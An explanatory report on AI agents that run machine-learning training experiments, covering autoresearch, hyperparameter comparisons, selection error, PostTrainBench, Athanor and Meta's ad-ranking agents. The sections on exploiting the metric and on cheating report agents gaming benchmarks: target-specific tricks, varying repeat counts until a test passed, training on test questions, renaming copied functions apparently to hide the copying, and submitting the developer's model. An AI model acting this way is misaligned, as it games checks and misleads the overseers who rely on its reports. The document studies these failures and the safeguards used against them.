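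The time limit also affects which changes succeed. An edit can lower the loss by helping the model learn more from each token, or by making the code faster so that it trains on more tokens in five minutes. As in successive halving, an edit that helps only in a longer run will look useless.

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes one session in which an agent lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 over 126 experiments, and another in which it lowered the loss to 0.9773 over 89. The longer session began by applying changes from an earlier one, such as halving the batch size and adding a ninth layer. The agent then lowered the loss further by changing how it set the initial weights and by adjusting weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training.

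Karpathy also ran the agent on nanochat, a larger project for training a small chat model. Over about two days, it tried roughly 700 changes on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The gains were additive and carried over to a 24-layer model. Together, the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

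Some of the kept changes fixed oversights in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. For example, according to the Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), the attention mechanism lacked a scaling factor, and one set of weights, the value embeddings, had no regularization to keep them from growing too large. For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent added two small architectural components from it, and the round cut the time further, to 1.65 hours.

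The agent chose the 700 changes, but a person had set almost everything else: the starting program, the text, the metric, the time limit and the instructions. According to Fortune, the instructions also covered what the agent must not change and when it should stop.

### Agents against classical optimizers

Critics quoted by Fortune said that Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, a set of automated search methods that AI companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from each result, though without more specific instructions it tends to do something close to hyperparameter tuning.

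In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine search methods on autoresearch's training program. They extracted 14 settings from the code automatically and chose a range for each by hand. Every method started from the same configuration and got 24 hours of training time on one processor. The team ran each method three times. The table shows the average best result and its standard deviation for some of the methods, including versions with different language models.

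| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | Any training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B agent | Any training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
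| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B agent | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

TPE is a form of Bayesian optimization. It divides past trials into a better and a worse group, then proposes settings that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one.

When every method had to choose from the same 14 settings, the classical methods clearly beat the language models. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this mainly to trials that ran out of memory. Two of the language-model methods had the full history of trials in their prompts, yet 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, about as many as in random search. TPE and CMA-ES keep a numerical summary of the results so far, which steers them away from settings that fail. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the agent in the table's last row did worst even though its trials almost never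 ran out of memory. It made very small changes and stayed close to its starting settings.

The agents did considerably better when they could edit code. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 0.0002 behind TPE, about a tenth of the standard deviation, which is too small a gap to separate them after only three runs each. The comparison also excludes the language models' thinking time, so the agents took longer than it shows.

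The hybrid did best. It builds on CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm that Akiba and colleagues used to merge models. On 30% of trials, it gives a language model the center, width and correlations of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, along with the best and most recent results, and lets the model replace CMA-ES's proposal. The model nearly always does, and CMA-ES learns from the outcome either way. Even with a language model of 0.8 billion parameters, the hybrid matched TPE, at 0.9766.

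A comparison can also mislead if only the agent starts from a good configuration. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) found that, for models trained on tables of data, most of the language model's apparent advantage came from the default settings it started with. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation and nothing measurable on held-out data. Classical search given the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then overtook it.

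Li's agents beat random search on dashcam video, but random search is a weak baseline. In the autoresearch test, it finished more than 0.01 behind TPE, a much larger gap than the one between TPE and the best code-editing agent. So far, the evidence favors classical search for choosing values from a known list. The case for agents is that they can make edits nobody has listed in advance. TPE, for example, could have found nanochat's missing scaling factor only if someone had already made it a setting.

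### Many agents and longer searches

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the work among agents with different specialties, such as architecture, data or the training schedule. Each agent forms a hypothesis, edits the code and submits a trial, which software outside the agent's control runs and scores. All agents read a shared record of earlier hypotheses, code changes, scores and crashes before they propose anything. People chose the specialties in advance and did not intervene during the search.

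| Task | Trials | Kept | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the loss of a model that fits in 16 megabytes | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 |
| Raise a small language model's benchmark score | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
| Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy, in seconds | 97 | 4 | 26.36 | 25.15 |

The benchmark score rose by 38.7%, but the starting recipe left room for an easy gain. One agent noticed that some layers used a slow attention routine and changed the design so that all 12 could use a fast one. Later agents used the saved time to train on more text. The starting score also came from a single run. On the first task, where the agents started from the best public recipe, the gain was only 0.81%.

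Ning and colleagues used that first task to find out what made the system work, giving each arrangement 200 trials.

| Arrangement | Improvements | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared record | 16 | 1.0731 |
| Ten identical agents with a shared record | 10 | 1.0745 |
| One general agent | 14 | 1.0754 |
| Ten specialists without the shared record | 3 | 1.0774 |

The record had the largest effect. Without it, 61.5% of trials exceeded the time limit for evaluation, compared with 19.0% when agents could see from the record that the best recipe was already close to the limit. Each arrangement ran only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

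At least 13% of the submissions in the main runs changed the architecture, so the agents did more than adjust numbers. Still, Ning and colleagues say the agents combined and adapted known techniques and produced nothing as new as the transformer was.

The company Prime Intellect ran a much larger search on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that fixes the model and data. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs by two agents over two weeks. The better agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

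The agents were less autonomous than those numbers suggest. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also when an agent broke the rules, fixated on one method or needed a restart. In its first session, the Claude agent was idle for about 22 hours because it kept stopping to ask for instructions. Both agents built on methods that human contestants had published, and neither improved the baseline when it had to use only new ideas.

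Three months later, the company tested 18 models without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. Almost every model found the same successful ideas, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. The best models stood out for how they ran experiments. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own code. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, which Safdar and Saadeldin's architecture agent could not do.

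### Selection error

A loop that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the ones that look best will overestimate what it has found. Because training is partly random, each score contains some noise:

measured loss = true loss + noise

The lowest score among many usually belongs to a recipe that was lucky as well as good. This bias is called selection error.

Suppose an agent tests n changes that have no effect at all, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of them appears to lower the loss by about

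σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.625/(n + 0.25))

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations above the average that exceeds a share q of the bell curve. For 10 useless changes the result is 1.5σ, and for 700 it is 3.1σ.

Autoresearch's rule would also keep several of those useless changes along the way. After k changes there are k + 1 scores, counting the baseline, and each is equally likely to be the lowest. The chance that the latest change sets a new record is therefore 1/(k + 1), and the expected number of records in 700 trials is

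1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes, so noise alone is a poor explanation for all of them. Some may still be useless, because after each real improvement the score to beat comes from a single new run, and the next useless change has a good chance of beating it by luck.

METR (2026) measured the size of this problem by testing six models on the NanoGPT speedrun and rerunning each apparent improvement more than 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both logged steady improvements, but their final programs were no faster than the one they started with. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, although their logs showed larger ones.

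METR compared these gains with the cost of human work, which it estimated at roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. On that basis, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person for budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 for budgets up to $2,300. Experiments made up most of the agents' costs, and a more efficient setup would have reduced that spending. The thresholds depend heavily on the human estimate, and fall to $120 and $160 respectively if people need only $1,000 for each 1%.

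### Correcting for luck

Averaging k runs of the same recipe divides the noise by √k, but repeating every experiment takes a lot of compute. Testing each change once and then rerunning the most promising ones with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, takes much less. The new averages must exclude the original lucky scores. The table compares some options for 700 useless changes.

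| Procedure | Training runs | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| One run for each change | 700 | 3.1σ |
| Eight runs for each change | 5,600 | 1.1σ |
| One run each, then eight new runs for the best 20 | 860 | 0.7σ |
| One run each, then eight new runs for the winner only | 708 | 0 |

Rerunning only the top-scoring variant gives an unbiased score with the fewest runs, but it misses any real improvement that scored too low by chance in its first run.

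Prime Intellect required eight runs on fixed seeds before it accepted a record. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of the official 3.28, so a recipe that only just missed the official target had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. This implies that the noise in a single run is about 0.0013, so if 700 useless changes were tested once each, the best would look about 0.004 better than it was. Even under the eight-run rule, if an agent submitted 700 recipes that only just missed the target, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%.

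Some of the models in that test found that the loss varies much less between two runs with the same seed than between runs with different seeds. Comparing two recipes on the same seed therefore cancels much of the noise, so the agent can detect smaller differences with the same number of runs.

Another safeguard is to remove changes one at a time and check whether the result gets worse. When Prime Intellect had its Claude agent do this and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps because some of the accumulated changes had been hurting performance.

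Developers need a hidden test that was not used in the search to detect whether the agent has adapted the recipe to one particular validation text. Rerunning with new seeds won't detect this. A rerun on a larger model checks whether a change works beyond the tiny model where the agent found it. The 24-layer nanochat run is good evidence that the 20 changes do so as a group, but it doesn't show which of them helped.

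### Exploiting the metric

An agent can also satisfy the metric without making a better recipe, and repeating the measurement doesn't help with this. In METR's experiment, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which made the last steps faster. Opus 4.8 let training run past the end of its schedule and stopped at the first check where the loss reached the target. Each trick did save about half a percent of the time, but works only for that exact target. The speedrun's maintainer would have rejected both as brittle. He judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting.

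In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, some agents also exploited the statistics by varying the number of repeats until a recipe passed the significance test. An agent that can check the average after every repeat and stop at a favorable result is more likely to pass by chance. The company therefore fixed the number of repeats at eight and prevented the agents from changing the seeds. Under the new rules, a language model that audited the runs every hour found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

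Ning and colleagues also prevented the agents from controlling the measurement. In the image-classifier task, for example, a separate script timed the training, so an agent could not report a false time. The agents still found savings unrelated to learning. Part of the 4.59% speedup came from skipping accuracy checks that the original program had made only for its log.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

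AIDE², a system from Weco AI, applies the cycle to the research agent's own scaffold, the code that controls how the agent searches and what it remembers. Rewriting the scaffold doesn't change the language model's weights, but it could affect how many variants the agent later produces and how good they are.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve the code for several tasks, some of which involve training models. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one solution per task. The outer loop grades the agent on private data that the agent never sees:

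g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_t

Here T is the number of tasks and r_t is the private score of the solution that agent a submitted for task t. Another agent then reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best one. The system keeps the rewrite only if it gets a higher grade.

In eight days, the system tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. One of the changes made the agent alternate between five strategies instead of always building on its best solution. Another replaced the full history in the agent's prompts with a short summary, making the prompts up to 50 times shorter.

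Selection error is a particular danger here because a rewrite that scores well by luck becomes the starting point for every later one. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four, but on two of them a version from halfway through the run beat the final one.

To measure how often the agents exploited a metric, the team also asked them to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then put the results into real training loops to see whether they still ran faster. The original agent exploited the test in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, although the grade had not rewarded this decline. The human-designed agent did so in 39%, only about three more cases than the final agent.

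Better research agents might also be better at improving research agents, which could speed up progress. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by letting the halfway version propose the rewrites in place of the human-designed agent. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, so they found no sign of acceleration. The grades varied too much between runs to rule it out, and the team could not afford more runs.

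In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) improved agents by training their weights. They had GPT-5 attempt 555 automatically generated research tasks many times and selected about 17,000 records of its better attempts. Smaller Qwen3 models trained on these records scored 6% to 9% higher on a benchmark of machine-learning research, and the training also helped on autoresearch. Choosing the records by score introduces selection error into the training data, since some attempts may have beaten the baseline by luck.

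## Agents that post-train language models

Agents can automate post-training more easily than pretraining, which they mostly have to study on tiny models. An agent can take a pretrained base model, train it for a few hours and test it the same day. Every attempt can also start from the same weights, which makes results easier to compare.

Post-training has no measure as convenient as validation loss. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Athanor* that the stages of post-training minimize different losses, whose values can't be compared. The agent therefore has to finish training a model and then run it on benchmarks. In their experiments, a reinforcement-learning job typically took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation another 26 minutes.

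### Training on examples that nobody wrote

An agent can choose the examples for fine-tuning, write the program that scores answers in reinforcement learning, and build the tasks that the model trains on. It can also change the algorithm, or the order and length of the training stages.

The examples can come from the model itself. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model answers each problem several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the ones that are left. Training minimizes

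loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the problem and y_t is the t-th token of an answer that the program kept. Suppose the model answers a math problem four times, twice wrongly, once correctly in 900 tokens and once correctly in 400. If the program keeps the shortest correct answer, training makes the 400-token answer more likely. Over thousands of problems, the model can become both more accurate and briefer, although people wrote none of the answers.

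Reinforcement learning often needs practice environments, which combine a task, some tools and a scoring program. A coding environment might contain a software project with a bug, along with tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. Building one by hand is slow, because someone has to install the software, get the tests running and check that they detect the bug. MiniMax had agents build coding environments for its M2 models. People decide what kind of environment to build, and agents can then produce far more than people could.

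A model can learn the wrong behavior from errors in its training environment. If the tests try only one input, for example, the model can earn the reward by writing code that works only for that input.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can post-train a model on their own. An agent gets one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and one benchmark on which to improve it. It has 10 hours on a single H100 graphics processor and access to the internet, but no starter code or training data. The seven benchmarks cover math, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (issuing correct commands to other software).

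In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Gemma model on HumanEval, a programming test. The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried first. The agent found a public set of coding examples, wrote a filter to remove test problems, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of the problems. A last training run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The agent's own language-model use cost $4.62.

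The overall score is a weighted average over the benchmarks, with weights

w_i ∝ 1 / (official score − base score)

so a point counts for more where the developers' own post-training gained less. One point on AIME, a difficult math contest, counts about three times as much as one on function calling.

Agents have improved quickly on this test. The table combines the original results with newer ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces an agent system with the same name.

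| Models tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| Trained by TrainExplorer, running GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| Developers' own post-trained models | 51.1 |

The third row shows that the base models know more than their first score suggests. They often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt partly fix this without any training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions. The latest scores are higher, but still 12 points below those of the developers' models.

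The gap varies greatly between tasks. Models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.4 on function calling, compared with 85.0 for the developers' models, but 26.4 on creative writing, compared with 70.2. The comparison favors the agent, because it trains a separate model for each benchmark, while the developers' models have to perform well on many tasks.

Agents tend to choose a method early and stick to it. In the original tests, every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning, and only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning. TrainExplorer counters this by giving its agents a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from. It also makes them change one component at a time, so that they can tell what caused an improvement. TrainExplorer switched strategies 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With the same model, GLM-5.2, Claude Code scored 31.7, more than seven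 points below TrainExplorer.

According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), AutoTrainess gives agents explicit workflows for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping logs. It raised GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench from 23.2 to 26.9. EvoTrainer is designed to improve the training software along with the model during reinforcement learning. RSI-Dojo instead generates post-training tasks and trains the agent's own weights on records of agents' attempts.

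#### Cheating

The rules prohibit agents from training on the test questions, tampering with the evaluation software or submitting a different model. A language model checks each run, and any run it flags gets the base model's score. In one set of runs, it flagged 23 cases across five agents of training on test data or material derived from it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them 10 times so that the model would memorize them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied coding problems from the test and changed the function names, apparently to hide the copying. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model after its own training attempts failed.

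Some violations may have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the function-calling test because the public dataset labels those questions as training data. In another run, the same model wrote that it was not allowed to generate data with OpenAI's paid service, but did so more than four hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its working memory by then.

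Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but the evidence for this is thin because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

### Athanor

Another weakness of PostTrainBench is that agents can repeatedly test their models on the benchmark that decides their score. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, designed Athanor to avoid this. Athanor's task is also harder, because agents must produce one model that does well in six areas instead of a separate specialized model for each.

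Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight graphics processors, worked for 104 hours on Qwen3-4B-Base. Their only instruction was to maximize its score on a development suite of six tests. People supplied public datasets and starter code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging, but gave no research advice.

Several safeguards protected the result:

- The agents could not change the evaluation software, which ran outside their sandbox.
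- Software removed material that overlapped with the tests from any dataset before the agents could train on it.
- The agents could not download or query any other language model.
- A second suite, which the agents didn't know existed, tested the same six abilities with different questions. Its math problems, for instance, came from contests held from November 2025 on, after Qwen had released the base model.
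- Before the start, the researchers fixed the rule for choosing which model would count.

The score on the development suite rose from 15.9 to 67.3. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the developer's own version for general use, scored 66.5. The table shows the scores on the hidden suite.

| Ability | Base model | Agents' model | Qwen's Instruct model | Qwen's Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
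| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Code | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

The agents' model and the Instruct model are statistically tied on both suites. The agents' model scored far below Qwen's Thinking model, which reasons at length before it answers. The Thinking model is arguably the fairer comparison, because the agents' model also writes out its reasoning first.

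The agents combined four known methods. The best ancestor of the final model scored 49.7 on the development suite after fine-tuning, 61.7 after reinforcement learning, 65.5 after merging and 66.1 after rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the merged models' own answers. (These scores come from an earlier measurement with shorter answer limits.)

One agent also found and fixed a subtle problem. The evaluation software used greedy decoding on most tests, meaning that the model always picks the most probable next token, and the fine-tuned model then often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Reinforcement learning didn't help at first, because it trained on randomly sampled answers, which rarely got stuck. The method, GRPO, generates several answers to each problem and gives answer i the advantage

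A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If four sampled answers are all correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The agent changed the code so that about a quarter of the answers used greedy decoding. If three sampled answers receive a reward of 1 and a looping greedy answer receives 0, the advantages are about +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for the loop. On the agent's own test problems, the number of loops fell from 86 to 18. The score on the development suite rose from 49.7 to 57.3, though the agent had also rebuilt its set of training problems.

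The agents guarded against selection error by retesting 23 of their best models. The first score was 0.4 points too high on average.

The agents were weaker at exploring. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main source, and they never ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. They examined only 43 of the 447 datasets available. They also checked the format and length of examples much more carefully than whether the answers were correct.

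The campaign cost about $11,800, 9% of which went to the agents' own language-model use. The last six points of improvement cost about $8,000. In all, the agents fully evaluated 174 models whose recipes they had largely chosen themselves.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out the kind of structure TrainExplorer adds. They report that earlier versions of Athanor, which required approval for each experiment, hindered stronger agents more than they helped them. This is an impression from experience rather than the result of a controlled test, and it doesn't contradict TrainExplorer's gains, which came with a weaker model.

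### Gains in one domain and losses in another

The agents in Athanor improved all six abilities, but from very low starting scores. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at whether gains in one domain reduce performance in others. Its agents had five rounds to improve a model at math, science, medicine, finance and code. In each round, an agent chose up to 40,000 public examples and a few training settings, and fixed software did the fine-tuning. The agent saw its scores on one set of tests, and the reported results come from another set it never saw. Software also rejected any example that shared a 13-word sequence with a test question.

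The table shows how the final models from Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, differed from the starting models, in percentage points.

| Base model | Math | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −6.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −1.8 | +5.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | −4.9 | +0.4 | +13.1 | +2.2 | +12.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | −2.4 | −4.1 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.2 |

The average change is +1.0 points, and most of the gain comes from one base model. Part of Ministral's improvement in medicine came from learning to end its answers with an option letter. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had similar trouble with math. In all nine combinations of agent and base model, the final model was worse at math than the starting model, though in one case by only 0.2 points.

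The math losses may have occurred because the limit on training data counted tokens, so an agent could fit in more examples by choosing short ones. In one run, Claude picked concise math solutions, and the model, which had relied on long reasoning, lost 20.1 points. In the next round, Claude went back to the base model and used long solutions instead. The math score recovered to above its starting level with a seventh as many examples.

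Later rounds often undid earlier gains. When Wang and colleagues used the model from the round with the best visible scores instead of the last round, Claude's average gain rose to 2.3 points. But in 43 of 45 cases, the model from another round did better on the individual domain, by 2.0 points on average. Keeping every domain's best result in one model is therefore a separate problem from finding good data.

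Agents might choose better training data if they read the examples more carefully. In 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged, the agent chose its data without opening any full examples, though it could see short previews. When a person reviewed the examples an agent had found and decided which to use, Ministral's average score across the five domains was 39.1, compared with 32.2 for the best agent. The person's lead was only about one point for Olmo, and the two were nearly equal for Qwen. The human choices also involved trade-offs, lowering the science score by 6.1 points for Qwen and 8.0 for Ministral.

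### From small open models to frontier systems

All of these experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues chose a small model so that the agents could train and test it many times, and they have not tested whether the recipe works on larger ones.

A large developer could afford to try this. Training compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use, so repeating Athanor's jobs on a model 100 times as large would cost about $1.1 million in processor time. But frontier developers also train on much longer tasks, which would raise the cost and delay the feedback that agents depend on.

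Small models can also learn from stronger ones. Athanor's agents could not query a stronger model, but their main dataset consisted of reasoning that a stronger model had written. Qwen's developers likewise trained their small models to imitate larger ones. The developer of the world's most capable model has no better model to copy, so it has to rely more on reinforcement learning and on data that its own models generate.

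The largest uncertainty is how well agents can train models for goals that are hard to score. A program can grade all six of Athanor's tests by fixed rules, but a released model must also write well, judge when to refuse a request and behave safely in situations that nobody tested. GPT-5.6 Sol fell furthest behind the developers' models in creative writing, which PostTrainBench grades with another language model. To automate training for such goals, a developer would need either a score that agents can't easily exploit or enough people to judge the answers, and human judging would slow the cycle down.

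## Agents running training experiments inside companies

The agents described so far mostly worked on public benchmarks or small open models. Some companies also use agents to run training experiments for their own products, and Meta has published the most detail. Its agents improve the models that choose which ads people see on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. These models predict outcomes such as whether a person will click on an ad, and they are not frontier language models. Meta trains many of them for different goals and types of ad. Improving one involves the same six steps as improving a language model, and each round can take days or weeks.

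### Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent

Meta built the Ranking Engineer Agent (REA) to carry out long series of experiments. REA gets its ideas from a database of past experiments, including failed ones, and from a research component that examines the model's current configuration and suggests new ways to improve it.

REA turns these ideas into a plan and estimates how much processor time the plan will need. It then waits for an engineer to agree to both. This is an *approval point*, a step at which work stops until a person agrees. The experiments usually go through three phases:

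1. In validation, REA tests the ideas separately and in parallel.
2. In combination, it puts the promising ideas together to see whether they reinforce one another.
3. In exploitation, it works intensively on the best candidates, within the approved computing budget.

REA first tests ideas separately, which saves compute, but it would probably reject both changes in a pair that helps only when combined. Prime Intellect's best agent found such pairs.

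An ordinary AI assistant works only while someone is using it, which doesn't suit training jobs that run for days. After REA launches a job, it shuts down, and a background system restarts it where it left off when the job finishes. Suppose a plan needs ten 20-hour runs, one after another. If an engineer takes 10 hours to get to each result and start the next run, the plan takes 290 hours, compared with 200 if an agent starts each run immediately.

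REA also handles routine failures. It consults a list of common problems, drops configurations that run out of memory or whose loss explodes, and debugs simple infrastructure faults. Engineers set its limits in advance. They use a checklist to decide what REA may access, and it works only on the code for ad-ranking models. Its runs pause or stop when they reach the agreed computing limit.

In REA's first production use, three engineers produced launch proposals for eight models. Meta says this work used to take two engineers per model, so eight models would have needed 16 engineers, about five times as many. Meta does not say how many of the proposed improvements it launched. The comparison is also between early REA users and past practice, so other changes in tools or staff could explain part of the gain.

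Meta also reports that REA "doubled average model accuracy" over baseline approaches on six models, but it doesn't define accuracy. A literal doubling is unlikely, since Meta says its models are so mature that meaningful improvements have become hard to find. The claim more likely means that REA's improvements were twice as large as those from earlier methods.

### Agentic ML Exploration

*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related system at Meta, built by many of the same engineers. A-MLE has more approval points than Meta describes for REA. The table shows how the six steps are divided between the agent and the engineer who reviews its work.

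| Step | Agent | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Suggests techniques that suit the model's current state | Approves a suggestion or substitutes another |
| Implement it | Edits a copy of the code and tests it | No separate approval |
| Launch a run | Plans the runs, submits them and retries after faults | Approves the planned runs and compute beforehand |
| Evaluate the result | Checks whether the gain is statistically significant and whether any group of ads or users does worse | Confirms the results and statistics |
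| Keep or discard the change | Ranks the candidates and drops those that don't work | Can ask for changes or end the session |
| Scale up or release | Writes a launch proposal | Revises it and sends it through the usual review |

An engineer reviews each idea before the agent trains a model on it. If the engineer approves the idea, the new variant still comes from a change the agent proposed.

Most of A-MLE's best suggestions came from recognizing that an existing technique that had worked on one model would probably work on a similar one. The agent can make these connections because it keeps notes on every technique and every model. Engineers could do this too, but they don't have the time. For example, 30 models and 20 techniques make 600 combinations, which would take one engineer about 23 years at two weeks each.

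Gao and colleagues give ranges for how many models the agent tried each kind of technique on. A candidate passed review if it produced a statistically significant gain and the reviewers accepted it without asking for more work.

| Technique | Models tried | Passed review |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | 8 or more | Majority |
| Changes to the optimizer or loss | 8 or more | Mixed |
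| New input features based on embeddings | 3 to 7 | Majority |
| Token-mixing architectures | 3 to 7 | Mixed |
| Larger architectures | 2 or fewer | Mixed |

These ranges imply at least 23 pairings of a model with a technique, each of which may have taken several runs. Gao and colleagues give no total for experiments, failed runs or launches, only that A-MLE completed several times as many investigations per engineer per week as engineers working by hand. An investigation counts as complete if it ends in a proposal or a documented failure.

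Engineers who chose the ideas themselves and used scripts to launch and evaluate the runs gained much less. Gao and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from linking the steps without waiting for a person, rather than from automating any single step.

The improvements were small. On one experimental model, enlarging the architecture lowered the prediction error by 0.44%, and several rounds of architecture changes lowered it by 0.58%. Combining architecture changes with ideas for more efficient training lowered it by 2.56% without slowing training.

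With gains this small, chance differences between runs can easily mislead. The agent sometimes recommended a change after a single run, so the team added a rule to repeat a run automatically when its results vary too much.

A real gain can also disappear because other engineers keep improving the same model. If the agent lowers an error from 1.000 to 0.990, but colleagues have meanwhile lowered it to 0.988 in another way, the agent's version is no longer the best. Someone then has to test whether the agent's change still helps when added to the colleagues' version. A-MLE compares its results with a regularly updated baseline, which reduces but doesn't eliminate this problem.

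Other failures had more to do with the agent's grasp of Meta's systems. It sometimes called functions that don't exist. Checks caught these errors before training began, but the errors still used up compute. The agent also mistook temporary infrastructure faults for failed training and gave up on good ideas too early.

Gao and colleagues argue that an agent's reliability depends more on its tools, tests and infrastructure than on the language model's reasoning ability. An agent with A-MLE's specialized knowledge correctly answered 68% of basic questions about a model's configuration and infrastructure, compared with 16% for an agent with general machine-learning tools and 8% for a language model without tools. But these questions were about Meta's internal systems, which a general-purpose model has had no chance to learn about.

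In their comparison of language models given the same tools and prompts, the stronger models completed over 90% of the work in multi-step tasks, while the weaker ones could not operate the system at all. Some invented job numbers or failed to wait for jobs to finish. Good tools therefore seem to matter most once the language model is capable enough.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Under a stressful, competitive prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement in the comparison, while GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of the gains it had made with an ordinary prompt.

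Advertising models suit this kind of automation unusually well because Meta has many similar models, numerical measures of error, and proven techniques it can transfer between them. A company working on a single frontier language model has fewer chances to reuse a successful technique, and its test runs cost more. Even for ad models, Gao and colleagues leave the design of new architectures to future work, in which they expect an engineer to act as chief architect.

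### MiniMax M2.7's part in its own development

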